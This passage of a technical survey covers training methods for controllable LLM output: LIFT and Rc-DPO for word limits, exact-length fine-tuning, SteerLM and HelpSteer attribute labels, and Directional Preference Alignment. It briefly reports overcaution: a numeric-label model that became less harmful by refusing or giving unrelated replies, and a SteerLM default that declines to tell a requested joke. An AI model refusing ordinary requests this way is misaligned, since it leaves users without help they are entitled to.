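| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, reached only 45.0% on Llama 2 70B at its stronger setting. It makes answers shorter overall, so more of them happen to fall under the limit, but it doesn't train the model to follow the limit stated in the prompt.

The gains in win rate come almost entirely from avoiding automatic losses. When its answers met the limit, Llama 2 70B won about 13.5% of the time after DPO and 14.6% after LIFT, and Llama 3 8B won about 12% after either. This comparison is rough, since the prompts on which the DPO models met the limit may have been easier. Still, it suggests that LIFT trained the models to stay within the limit but did little else to improve their answers.

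A harder test shrank the limits step by step to a tenth of their original size. Most limits in the training data were between 50 and 300 words, while nearly all of the shrunken ones were below 50, so the models had trained on few limits that short. Llama 2 70B trained with LIFT kept its violation rate below 10% throughout. With ordinary DPO the rate rose to almost 100%, and with R-DPO it rose similarly. A second benchmark added limits to questions from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. There the LIFT model's violation rate stayed below 20%, while both alternatives passed 80% once the limits fell below 60% of their original size.

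That test counts only violations, and a very short answer can obey a limit and still be useless. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help improving their handwriting, and the LIFT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct answers under several word limits. With a limit of 80 words, it gives tips on pens, practice and posture in 70. With a limit of 40, it gives a condensed version in 31. With a limit of 20, the whole reply is "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!", which is within the limit but gives no advice.

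The published version of LIFT also covers a narrow range of requests, since every training prompt uses the same sentence to set a maximum word count. The researchers left other wordings, minimum lengths and units other than words to future work.

### Users who set no limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that LIFT causes no loss of performance on ordinary prompts. Its appendix gives a less tidy picture. In the table below, the figure before each arrow is for ordinary DPO and the figure after it is for LIFT. The last two columns are scores out of ten on MT-Bench, without limits:

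| Starting model | Average words | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench, all | MT-Bench, maths, coding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 211 → 220 | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% | 7.45 → 7.54 | 5.30 → 4.77 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 218 → 242 | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% | 7.58 → 7.45 | 5.03 → 4.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 188 → 158 | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.11 → 6.99 | 4.90 → 4.40 |
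| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 308 → 285 | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% | 8.38 → 8.32 | 6.30 → 6.27 |

(The paper prints the two category scores for Llama 3 8B the other way round, but only this order reproduces its overall scores.)

Llama 3 8B Instruct had the largest fall in win rate, 3.1 points. Its length-controlled rate hardly changed, because its answers became 23 words shorter and the correction attributes the lost wins to length. Llama 2 70B Chat's answers grew by 24 words, but its win rate rose by only 0.3 points, even though the judge favors longer answers, and its length-controlled rate fell by 2.8. The paper's discussion makes the results look more uniform than they are, because it quotes only the win rate for Llama 2 70B Chat and relies on the length-controlled rate for the two Llama 3 models, whose win rates fell.

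Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of a difference between two win rates near 25% would be about 2.1 points over 805 prompts, so a fall of 3.1 points is about 1.5 standard errors. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same prompts. But training a model twice on the same data also produces differences, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

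The scores for mathematics, coding and reasoning are more consistent, since they fell in all four models. Llama 2 70B's overall score rose only because its gains in subjects like writing and the humanities outweighed a drop of 0.53 in this group. The scores may have fallen because these answers often need room to work through a problem and much of the new training data rewards the shorter answer, though this doesn't fit Llama 2 70B well, since its answers on this benchmark grew from 189 words to 275. The group contains only about 30 questions, so a handful of answers going from right to wrong could produce the drop. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall one time in sixteen.

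The results therefore rule out a collapse in default helpfulness, but not a loss of a few points. How much such a loss would matter depends on the starting model. For Llama 2 70B, which had no earlier preference training, LIFT improved both control and default helpfulness, adding 9.0 points to the win rate with limits and 1.3 points without. Products are built on tuned models like Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already obeyed most limits. For that model, LIFT added half a point with limits and took away 3.1 without. The two benchmarks use different baselines, so the points aren't strictly comparable, but this looks like a bad trade because most prompts contain no limit.

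The researchers chose when to stop training by averaging the win rates on validation prompts with and without limits. A developer who cared more about default responses could give the prompts without limits more weight and might reach a different compromise.

### Moving the length-controlled win rate

A model that obeys word limits also makes it easy to test the length-controlled win rate, which is meant to stay the same when only length changes. The researchers gave the LIFT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct the AlpacaEval prompts with word limits, scaled all the limits up or down together, and computed the length-controlled win rate each time. It ranged from 23% to 29%, even though the model's weights and the questions were the same. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 22.9%, and Mistral Medium, a larger commercial model, scored about 29%.

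The paper takes this as proof that the score can still be manipulated. That is a fair conclusion about the leaderboard, but part of the six-point range may reflect real differences in quality. An answer written to a suitable limit can be better than a rambling one, and a correction for length should not remove that advantage.

The finding also weakens the paper's own evidence about defaults. If length alone can shift the length-controlled win rate by six points, a change from 26.3% to 26.5% while the answers get shorter doesn't establish that their quality stayed the same. The paper's remedy is to put the limit in the prompt, so that extra words lead to a loss instead of a win. This works for comparing models under a limit but not for judging their default behavior, which can only be tested with prompts that set no limit.

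### Comparing two prompts for one answer

Cai and colleagues object to LIFT's flipped pairs because, when a length limit makes the worse answer the preferred one, the model may learn that length matters more than content. They presented an alternative at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 that aims to both reduce length bias and improve obedience to length limits.

They started with reward models trained on ordinary pairs of answers from OpenAssistant. One of these, built on a small Qwen model from Alibaba, matched the human labellers' choice 84% of the time when the preferred answer was up to 50 words longer, but only 39% of the time when it was up to 50 words shorter. Replacing each question with an unrelated one left the reward models' choices unchanged in at least 85% of cases. The models rewarded length but had not learned to compare it with a stated limit. When two answers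 had the same meaning and only one met the word limit, the models scored that one higher about half the time.

LIFT-style training quickly fixed the second fault. Cai and colleagues extended LIFT to include minimum lengths ("or more") and trained reward models on variants of this method, which they called LIFT-plus. Accuracy on word limits rose to between 85% and 95%, even when the words "empty prompt" replaced every question, so a model could learn the limits without reading the question. Cai and colleagues say that accuracy on content suffered, but their figures only partly support this. Of twelve reward models, six did worse on content than the ordinary ones and six did better. The clear losses were on Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell from 59% to 51% with flipped pairs and to 50% with empty prompts.

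Their own method keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts. Let $c^-$ be a limit that the answer breaks and $c^+$ one that it meets. The preferred answer $y_w$ from an ordinary pair should score higher for the plain prompt than for the same prompt with a limit it breaks. The rejected answer $y_l$ should score higher for a prompt with a limit it meets than for the plain one. Cai and colleagues write both as Bradley–Terry comparisons:

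$$P\big(x \succ (x,c^-) \mid y_w\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,c^-,y_w)\big)$$

$$P\big((x,c^+) \succ x \mid y_l\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,c^+,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With the earlier pair, the 300-word winner should score higher for the plain question than for the question with "200 words or less", and the 120-word loser should score higher with "150 words or less" than without it. Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so neither its length nor its quality can explain the preference. The reward model's score has to depend on whether the answer fits the limit, and nobody has to label the worse answer as the winner. Training raises the probability of both preferences and also uses the ordinary pairs, so the model keeps learning to judge content.

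Both kinds of comparison are necessary. A reward model trained on only the first kind can learn that any limit lowers the score, and one trained on only the second can learn that any limit raises it. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy on word limits fell to between 33% and 46%, which is worse than guessing. Even the full set never pairs a preferred answer with a limit that the answer meets. This omission does not seem to have hurt the reward models, since the test of word limits includes such answers.

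Using the idea in DPO takes an extra step. The score that DPO reads off the language model leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in an ordinary pair, but not here, because the prompts differ. Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the roles and treat the prompt as the thing to be predicted from the answer. The leftover term then depends only on the answer, which both sides share. Bayes' rule turns the result into the joint probability of prompt and answer, which a language model can compute by reading the two as one text:

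$$j_\theta(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}$$

The new loss, Rc-DPO (for "response-conditioned"), puts this score in place of *r* in both comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(j_\theta(x,y_w) - j_\theta((x,c^-),y_w)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(j_\theta((x,c^+),y_l) - j_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The joint probability includes the probability of the user's own words, so the model can lower the first half of the loss by assigning a lower probability to the limit sentence, without improving its answers. The second half of the loss has the opposite effect, so the two should largely cancel.

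### Results of the response-conditioned method

To test reward models on content, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers so that the better one was longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. Twenty volunteers who checked samples agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. Across six starting models, ordinary reward models scored 54–61%, ODIN, which was designed for this task, scored 56–68%, and the response-conditioned models scored 70–73%. On word limits, the response-conditioned models scored 85–93%, nearly matching LIFT-plus at 84–95%.

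The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. A small Qwen model trained with PPO averaged 597 words on AlpacaEval when trained with an ordinary reward model, 336 with ODIN, and 277 with the response-conditioned model. Its win rates against the starting model were 40%, 45% and 49%, respectively.

The DPO experiments tested both the default and the control. The win share is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's. GPT-4o could also rate the two answers as tied, so a share below 50% doesn't necessarily mean training made the model worse.

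| Starting model and method | Win share, no limit | Words, no limit | Limits obeyed | Words, with limit | Win share, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, DPO | 28.4% | 261 | 89.7% | 137 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, R-DPO | 34.2% | 235 | 90.9% | 131 | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, LIFT-plus | 25.7% | 196 | 100% | 24 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Rc-DPO | 44.6% | 228 | 100% | 108 | 50.8% |
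| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO | 42.5% | 248 | 87.7% | 150 | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, R-DPO | 42.6% | 216 | 87.0% | 151 | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, LIFT-plus | 47.9% | 154 | 100% | 35 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Rc-DPO | 64.3% | 205 | 100% | 90 | 64.7% |

On both models, Rc-DPO performed best without a word limit and tied for best at obeying limits. The judge's instructions were to reward conciseness, which helps any method that shortens answers, but this can't fully explain Rc-DPO's lead without a limit. R-DPO's answers without a limit were within 11 words of Rc-DPO's on average on both models, but won far less often.

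As could be expected from the 68% figure, models trained with LIFT-plus learned to treat a limit as a request for brevity, and gave answers of 24 or 35 words when the limits averaged 180. A base Llama 3.1 8B trained the same way averaged just under seven words. When the prompt set a minimum instead, base models trained with LIFT-plus wrote more than 600 words. The models in the original LIFT paper didn't behave like this. Given limits, the LIFT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 161 words and won a quarter of its comparisons against a strong baseline. Cai and colleagues treat the failure as a flaw in LIFT itself, but it may come from the added minimums or from some detail of the training. A direct comparison between Rc-DPO and LIFT as published would be more informative.

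Rc-DPO also leaves much of the allowance unused, with averages of 108 and 90 words. A judge told to value conciseness won't penalize this, but somebody who asks for "180 words or less" may want close to 180. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and Cai and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Training on the model's own answers

Both methods so far train on answers that other people or models wrote, so the model can learn other things from them besides what a word limit means. Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, separated the two effects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to hit an exact length, which is stricter than staying under a maximum. The length could be measured in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimetres of print in 12-point Times New Roman.

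Their data needs no preference labels at first. They took questions and answers from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, measured the length of each answer, and added a request for exactly that length to the question, so the existing answer always has the requested length. Before training, the model missed the requested length by 108% on average. Three passes through the data reduced the average error to 6.05%, and further training with ORPO, which combines imitation of good answers with a preference term, reduced it to 3.12%.

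This model's answers also became more like ChatGPT's in style, although nobody had asked for that change. Schenke and Baumann therefore trained a second model in the same way, but on answers that Llama 3.1 itself had written before any length training. Its answers were as close in meaning to the reference answers as the original model's were, probably because it was imitating text it would have produced anyway and mainly had to learn the link between the request and the length. However, it followed the requested lengths less closely than the first model did.

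The test prompts all stated a length, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the default. The quality measures were also weak, covering only grammar and similarity of meaning. When Schenke and Baumann asked the first model for the air-speed of an unladen swallow at several lengths, its answers ranged from 25 to 100 miles per hour, and some replies contradicted themselves. Such errors hardly affect the similarity score.

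The skill was also narrow. When asked for 10 characters, the first model wrote 74, because its training had included no answers that short. Neither model learned to hit a word count, the unit people are most likely to specify. LIFT's models handled limits well below most of those in their training data, but a maximum is easier to meet than an exact length, because any short enough answer meets it.

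*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) also uses relabelling. Prompting a model with feedback about its answer's length sometimes made it reach the target length but give a worse answer, so the researchers instead fine-tuned on answers the model had generated, after changing the length requested in each prompt to the answer's actual length. This generally improved length control while balancing it against answer quality. A rival method, RULER, which adds special length tokens to the prompt, controlled length more closely but produced worse answers.

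## Training one model with adjustable attributes: SteerLM and Directional Preference Alignment

Relabelling old answers with their true length is easy because a program can count the words. Properties such as humour, complexity and helpfulness can't be counted, so *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), developed at the chip company NVIDIA, trains a second model to estimate them. The main language model takes a prompt and a list of numbers, one for each attribute of the answer that a user can set.

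### SteerLM in four steps

The first step is to train the attribute predictor. The researchers used OpenAssistant, which has human ratings of each answer on 13 attributes. They kept seven of these (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. They then trained a language model to take a prompt and an answer and output the ratings as a line of text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". This model serves as a reward model that gives seven scores instead of one.

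Next, the predictor labels the training data. It relabels even the answers people had already rated, because some raters are stricter than others and a single model is more consistent. It also labels unrated conversations, so the researchers could add 348,600 of them from Anthropic's public dataset.

The third step trains a fresh copy of the base model to produce each answer from its prompt and its labels. With *a* for the list of attribute values, the loss is

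$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x, a, y_{<i})\Big].$$

This is ordinary imitation of example answers, except that the model is also given the attribute labels, *a*. The labels make bad answers useful as training data, because a model that imitates a poor answer labeled "quality:2" learns to write such answers when the label is 2, instead of learning to write poorly in general.

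In an optional last step, the trained model answers the training prompts under many combinations of attributes, always with quality set to 9, and the predictor scores the answers. The model then trains on its own answers, labelled with those scores. For example, if the model was asked for humour 5 and the predictor scored its answer at 2, the answer is labelled humour 2.

### A default made of labels

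A SteerLM model needs attribute labels with every prompt, so the developer has to supply them when the user doesn't. Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. The default distribution is then *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*₀) rather than *p*(*y*|*x*), where *a*₀ is the developer's chosen setting.

The labels improved the answers under this default. Dong and colleagues tested versions of a 43-billion-parameter model on 80 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the table gives each version's total as a share of ChatGPT 3.5's. Each row adds one change to the row above it:

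| Training | Share of ChatGPT 3.5's score |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant answers without labels | 79.7% |
| Human labels added | 96.2% |
| Further training on the 3,400 best answers | 98.1% |
| Predicted labels in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| More conversations added | 103.7% |
| Training on the model's own answers | 104.2% |

The biggest gain, 16.5 points, came from adding labels to the same conversations. The data that made control possible also improved the default answers, whereas training on word limits had seemed to make them slightly worse. The baseline was weak, though, because it imitated every answer in the dataset, including the poor ones. The table is therefore good evidence that training with labels beats indiscriminate imitation, but weaker evidence of how it compares with preference training.

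Length may explain some of the final score. The finished model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Ratings based on GPT-4's verdicts imply that the model would beat ChatGPT 3.5 66% of the time, while ratings from twelve human volunteers imply 59%. None of the seven attributes was length, so users had no label for requesting shorter answers. If OpenAssistant's raters tended to give long answers high marks, the label "quality:9" would have partly reflected length.

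Default attribute labels can also override what the user types. When a user types "Tell me a joke", the model tells one if humour is set to 9, but replies "I don't know any jokes" if it is set to 6 or below. Humour defaults to 0, so a user who asks for a joke without changing the settings won't get one. Dong and colleagues present this as an advantage for chatbots that need to stay formal, but in a general assistant it would be a failure of default helpfulness.

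Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity setting more systematically, on 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. Raising the label from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity score, measured by an automatic classifier, from 0.063 to 0.104, with scores rising in order at the settings in between. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. The label therefore changes toxicity in the intended direction, but the difference across the whole scale is fairly small. Dong and colleagues propose using such settings for game characters and safety testing, and suggest that developers could withhold them from users without an acceptable purpose.

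### HelpSteer and a label for verbosity

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 37,120 answers that NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model wrote in reply to about 10,000 prompts. A pool of about 200 annotators rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (how much detail an answer contains).

The annotators rated each answer on its own instead of choosing between two, and they scored helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately. Separate scores distinguish a preference for detail from a preference for accuracy, which a choice between two answers combines. Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and only weakly with verbosity (0.26).

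By default, *HelpSteer* sets quality and all five new attributes to 4, which puts verbosity and complexity at their maximum. Creativity, humour and toxicity, which come from OpenAssistant, stay at 0. A Llama 2 70B model trained with these attributes scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, with answers averaging 1,193 characters. The same model fine-tuned without labels scored 6.29, with answers half as long. Length can't be the whole explanation, because human volunteers preferred the SteerLM model to Llama 2 70B Chat in 57.5% of comparisons, even though Llama 2 70B Chat's answers were longer.

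Some attributes control the output more effectively than others. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. The reading-level formula is based only on the length of words and sentences, so it may understate the change. For example, when asked what gravity is, the model set to low complexity describes a force that pulls everything together, while the model set to high complexity mentions the curvature of spacetime.

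The demonstration shows that the verbosity label works, but it includes no helpfulness scores for the short answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether a 422-character answer is a good short answer or a long one with the useful parts missing.

### SteerLM 2.0 and Bayes' rule

The numbers on such a scale have no fixed meaning. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second dataset, collected using stronger models. Its answers averaged 1,493 characters, compared with 497 in the first, but the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. The researchers found that setting verbosity and complexity to 4 by default now gave worse answers than setting them to 2, so they changed the default. In a product with saved settings, a user who had chosen "verbosity 4" under the old model would have got noticeably different answers from the new one.

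*HelpSteer2* also identifies a weakness in the original method, which does not enforce the requested values. The model learns to imitate labelled answers, but it isn't penalized if an answer it writes under "verbosity:1" would get a different score from the predictor. The optional fourth step does score the model's answers, but it only changes the label to match the answer. When the prompt already makes the answer fairly predictable, the model can not use the label and still have only a slightly higher loss.

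SteerLM 2.0 begins by working out how a perfectly obedient model would behave. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid a, x) \;\propto\; p(a \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The last factor is the probability that a model without labels gives the answer. The factor before it is the predictor's estimate of the probability that the answer has the attributes *a*. As an invented example, suppose the unlabelled model gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time. The predictor assigns "verbosity:1" a probability of 60% for the short answer and 5% for the long one. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.12 for the short answer and 0.04 for the long one, so a model that follows the label should give the short answer 75% of the time.

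Nobody can do this sum over every possible answer, so SteerLM 2.0 approximates it with samples. The original SteerLM model, *q*, writes ten answers to a prompt, and each one gets a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{p(a \mid x, y_i)\; p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

Dividing by *q* corrects for some answers being more likely than others to turn up in the sample. The program scales the ten weights to add up to 1 and compares them with the shares that the model being trained gives the same answers. Training raises an answer's probability if the model's share is too low and lowers it if the share is too high. The researchers did this for 20,000 prompts, then repeated the process using samples from the improved model.

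In theory the training should cover many combinations of attributes. The researchers were mainly interested in good answers, so they used one, the new default of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. These are their results with Llama 3 70B:

| Version | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 7.96 | 32.9% | 1,514 |
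| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1% | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 31.1% | 1,523 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 29.9% | 1,472 |

SteerLM 2.0 was designed to make models follow requested attribute values more closely. It raised the MT-Bench score by 0.11, while the length-controlled win rate fell by less than its standard error of about 1.4 points. Both scores measure the model's default output, so they don't show whether a user who asks for "verbosity:0" is more likely to get it.

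### SteerLM as another team's baseline

SteerLM's approach did badly in one outside test. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) argue that labels should be words because words carry more information than scores. They had GPT-3.5 sort answers to Anthropic's prompts into four groups, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful", and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with those phrases as labels. They trained another copy with the same verdicts written as numbers in SteerLM's style, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". In each round, the model answered new prompts given the best label, GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the model trained on the results.

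The number of "Harmless and very helpful" answers rose by 49% with phrases, but did not improve on the starting model with numbers. The numeric version became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer or giving unrelated replies. It also reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A very high value usually means that the writing is strange or broken.

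*HelpSteer* found the opposite. Its SteerLM model had the lowest perplexity of the six models tested, 2.9 compared with 8.2 for the version without labels. The two implementations had little in common beyond the numeric labels. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used a much smaller model and two attributes, trained repeatedly on the model's own output, and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The original SteerLM learns mostly from existing conversations, which should keep its writing closer to normal. So the high perplexity probably comes from Abadal Lloret and colleagues' version, not from SteerLM in general. The advantage of phrases is easier to believe, because a model has already learned something about what "very helpful" means before this training starts, but has to learn what "helpful:2" means from scratch.

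### Asking for a direction

A SteerLM user can request a combination of scores that no response could have. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Such a summary may not exist, in which case the model is working from a combination of labels it never saw in training, and the results are unpredictable. In their own method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), the user states how much each property matters instead of requesting particular scores.

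A reward model gives every answer a list of scores, here $r_1$ for helpfulness and $r_2$ for verbosity. The user supplies a direction $v = (v_1, v_2)$ of length 1, meaning that $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$. The value of an answer to that user is

$$R(x, v, y) = v_1\, r_1(x,y) + v_2\, r_2(x,y).$$

In an invented example, answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.2. The direction (1, 0) counts only helpfulness, so A scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7. The direction (0.8, −0.6) also penalizes verbosity, so A scores 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 and B scores higher, at 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44.

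Fixing the vector's length at 1 removes a redundancy, because doubling both numbers would not change how the answers rank. Only the ratio of the verbosity weight to the helpfulness weight matters, ignoring sign. In the direction (0.8, −0.6) this ratio is 0.75, so an answer that scores one point higher on verbosity must score 0.75 points higher on helpfulness to rank equally. The choice between A and B flips at a ratio of one third. The length penalty in R-DPO sets a similar trade-off, but the developer chooses it before training for all users, whereas DPA lets each user choose their own.

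For that to work, the model has to train across directions. The objective is the average value over prompts, directions and the model's own answers:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{v,\,x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v)}\big[\,v_1 r_1(x,y) + v_2 r_2(x,y)\,\big]$$

To pursue it, Wang, Lin and colleagues drew five directions for each prompt and had the model write 16 answers for each direction. They kept the answer with the highest *R* and fine-tuned the model to produce it when given the same prompt and direction, with the direction written as numbers in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). They ran four rounds of about 60 GPU-hours each. The first round needed a model that already responded to settings, so they trained a SteerLM model to write that round's answers.

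The directions ran from (1, 0) to about (0.71, −0.71), where an extra point of verbosity cancels a point of helpfulness. The DPA paper left out directions that reward verbosity, on the ground that helpful answers tend to be long anyway. A user can ask DPA for less detail than the most "helpful" answer contains, but not for more.

### DPA against SteerLM and DPO

The experiments used Mistral 7B. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared DPA with Zephyr-β, a public DPO model with the same starting point and preference dataset, and with a SteerLM model they trained on the same data. They collected answers to 2,000 prompts under ten directions and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. DPO has no setting to vary, so it gives a single point, while DPA and SteerLM each give a curve. DPA's curve lay clearly beyond SteerLM's and beyond the DPO point, so a DPA user could get answers that were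 at least as helpful without being wordier. Each round of training moved DPA's curve further out.

However, the reward model that scored this test had also selected DPA's training answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only "competitive" with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate answers differently, so fitting one closely doesn't guarantee a good result from the other. DPA is still useful because it offers a range of verbosity from one model, at roughly the quality of a good model without adjustable settings.

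DPA does not specify a default direction for users who don't supply one. The obvious choice is (1, 0), which rewards only helpfulness. It is also the only direction that does not penalize length, so any length bias in the helpfulness score would carry over into the default output.

### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

In the example, A and B are both on the Pareto front because A is more helpful and B is less wordy, so choosing either one means giving up some helpfulness or some brevity.

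The standard way to find points on the front is to maximize a weighted sum of rewards. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) gives the usual version, in which each objective has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1. Because these weights can't be negative, discouraging verbosity requires a reward for brevity. If every weight is positive, the outcome with the highest weighted sum must be on the front, because any outcome that was better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. Changing the weights moves the highest-scoring outcome along the front.

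Weighted sums can miss some points on the front. A third answer of medium length, C = (0.78, 0.5), would be less wordy than A and more helpful than B, so it would also be on the front, but no direction would select it. With a verbosity penalty of one third, A and B tie at 0.63 and C scores 0.61. A scores higher than C at smaller penalties, and B does at larger ones. A user who gradually turns down verbosity would therefore jump from the long answer to the short one.

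A SteerLM user could ask for C directly by requesting medium verbosity, though users can also request an answer that doesn't exist. In Directional Preference Alignment, an answer like C can exist without any direction that selects it. A plot of averages over 2,000 prompts wouldn't show the jumps between answers, because different prompts switch at different directions and averaging them produces a smooth curve.

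### One conditioned model or many separate ones

A developer could also train a separate model for each weighting. Write *J*(*v*, θ) for the average reward that a model with weights θ earns under direction *v*. Then

$$\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_v\big[J(v,\theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max_\theta J(v,\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the best that a single model can do across all directions, and the right side is what separate models, each trained for one direction, could do. The two sides are equal if one set of weights can be optimal for every direction. A large network that takes two extra numbers as input may have ample capacity for that. The inequality also assumes perfect training. With limited data, the single model might even do better than the separate ones, because what it learns about good short answers could help it produce good medium-length ones.

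Training a single adjustable model takes much less compute and storage than training a specialist for each preference. Four rounds of DPA took about 240 GPU-hours, so training ten specialists for that long each would take about 2,400, and the developer would have to store and serve all ten. As a compromise, "soup" methods train one model per objective and average the models' weights in the proportions the user asks for. Two objectives need only two models, but the program has to compute a new average whenever somebody changes the proportions.

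Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published in 2024, also uses one model but takes in the user's weights differently. DPA puts them in the prompt as text, while CLP, according to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), injects them into the attention layers, which relate each token to the others. The numbers then affect the computation directly, so the model doesn't have to learn to read "0.8, −0.6" as an instruction.

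Later methods vary where the numbers go in. Many use low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the network. Panacea (2024) puts the user's preference weights inside such an adapter. HoE (2025) trains several adapters as specialists and adds routers that pick and combine them. This restores some of the specialisation of separate models at a fraction of the size. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) trains its adapters together, and *One Model for All* (2026) also aims for a single controllable model for several objectives. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* applies the same approach to the model's sensitivity to risk.

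To measure how much performance a single conditioned model loses, a researcher would train specialist models for several directions and compare their scores with the conditioned model's, preferably using a judge that wasn't used in training. DPA's comparison with DPO is only a rough substitute, because the DPO model, Zephyr-β, learned from overall preferences and not from a particular weighting of helpfulness and verbosity. DPA roughly matched Zephyr-β when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, which suggests that sharing one model doesn't reduce performance much, at least with two objectives and 7 billion parameters. The result could be different with ten objectives, because there would be far more directions to cover.

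### Learning the control during pretraining

All these methods add control after a model has already learned to predict text. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build it in during pretraining on ordinary documents. They cut each document into short segments and note which of 844 features each segment contains. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise and name. A separate part of the network processes the features, and the part that generates the text can use them but can't change them.

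In training, the features describe the segment that the model is about to predict, so they contain information that the earlier text lacks. With *C* for the earlier text, *Y* for the next segment and *F* for its features, the most the model can gain by using them is

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the next segment. The larger this quantity, the stronger the pressure on the model to rely on the features. Castillo and colleagues increase it by splicing segments together so that the earlier text is a worse guide to what follows. The same reasoning applies to SteerLM's labels, which a model can ignore when the prompt gives most of the answer away.

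The model also learns to predict the features of the next segment, and it uses those predictions by default when nobody sets the features. SteerLM's default is the same list of numbers for every prompt, so a request for a joke could be answered under the setting "humor:0". A model that predicts the features could in principle predict humorous ones when the prompt calls for them.

Users can describe what they want in a sentence without knowing the 844 features, and a small trained component translates the description into those features. On descriptions it had not seen, its translations had an average similarity of 0.41 to settings fitted from labelled examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. Looking up features with similar descriptions gave 0.03.

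Castillo and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model can be steered more strongly than comparable open models can with prompting or activation steering (which alters a model's internal state during generation), and that it stays fluent. They call its steering only competitive with that of one of those models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, though their model had trained on less than 5% as many tokens. SteerLM's developers could add a verbosity label by fine-tuning again, but because this model's controls are built in during pretraining, adding one that no combination of its 844 features can express may require a new pretraining run.

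## Setting how long a reasoning model thinks: L1

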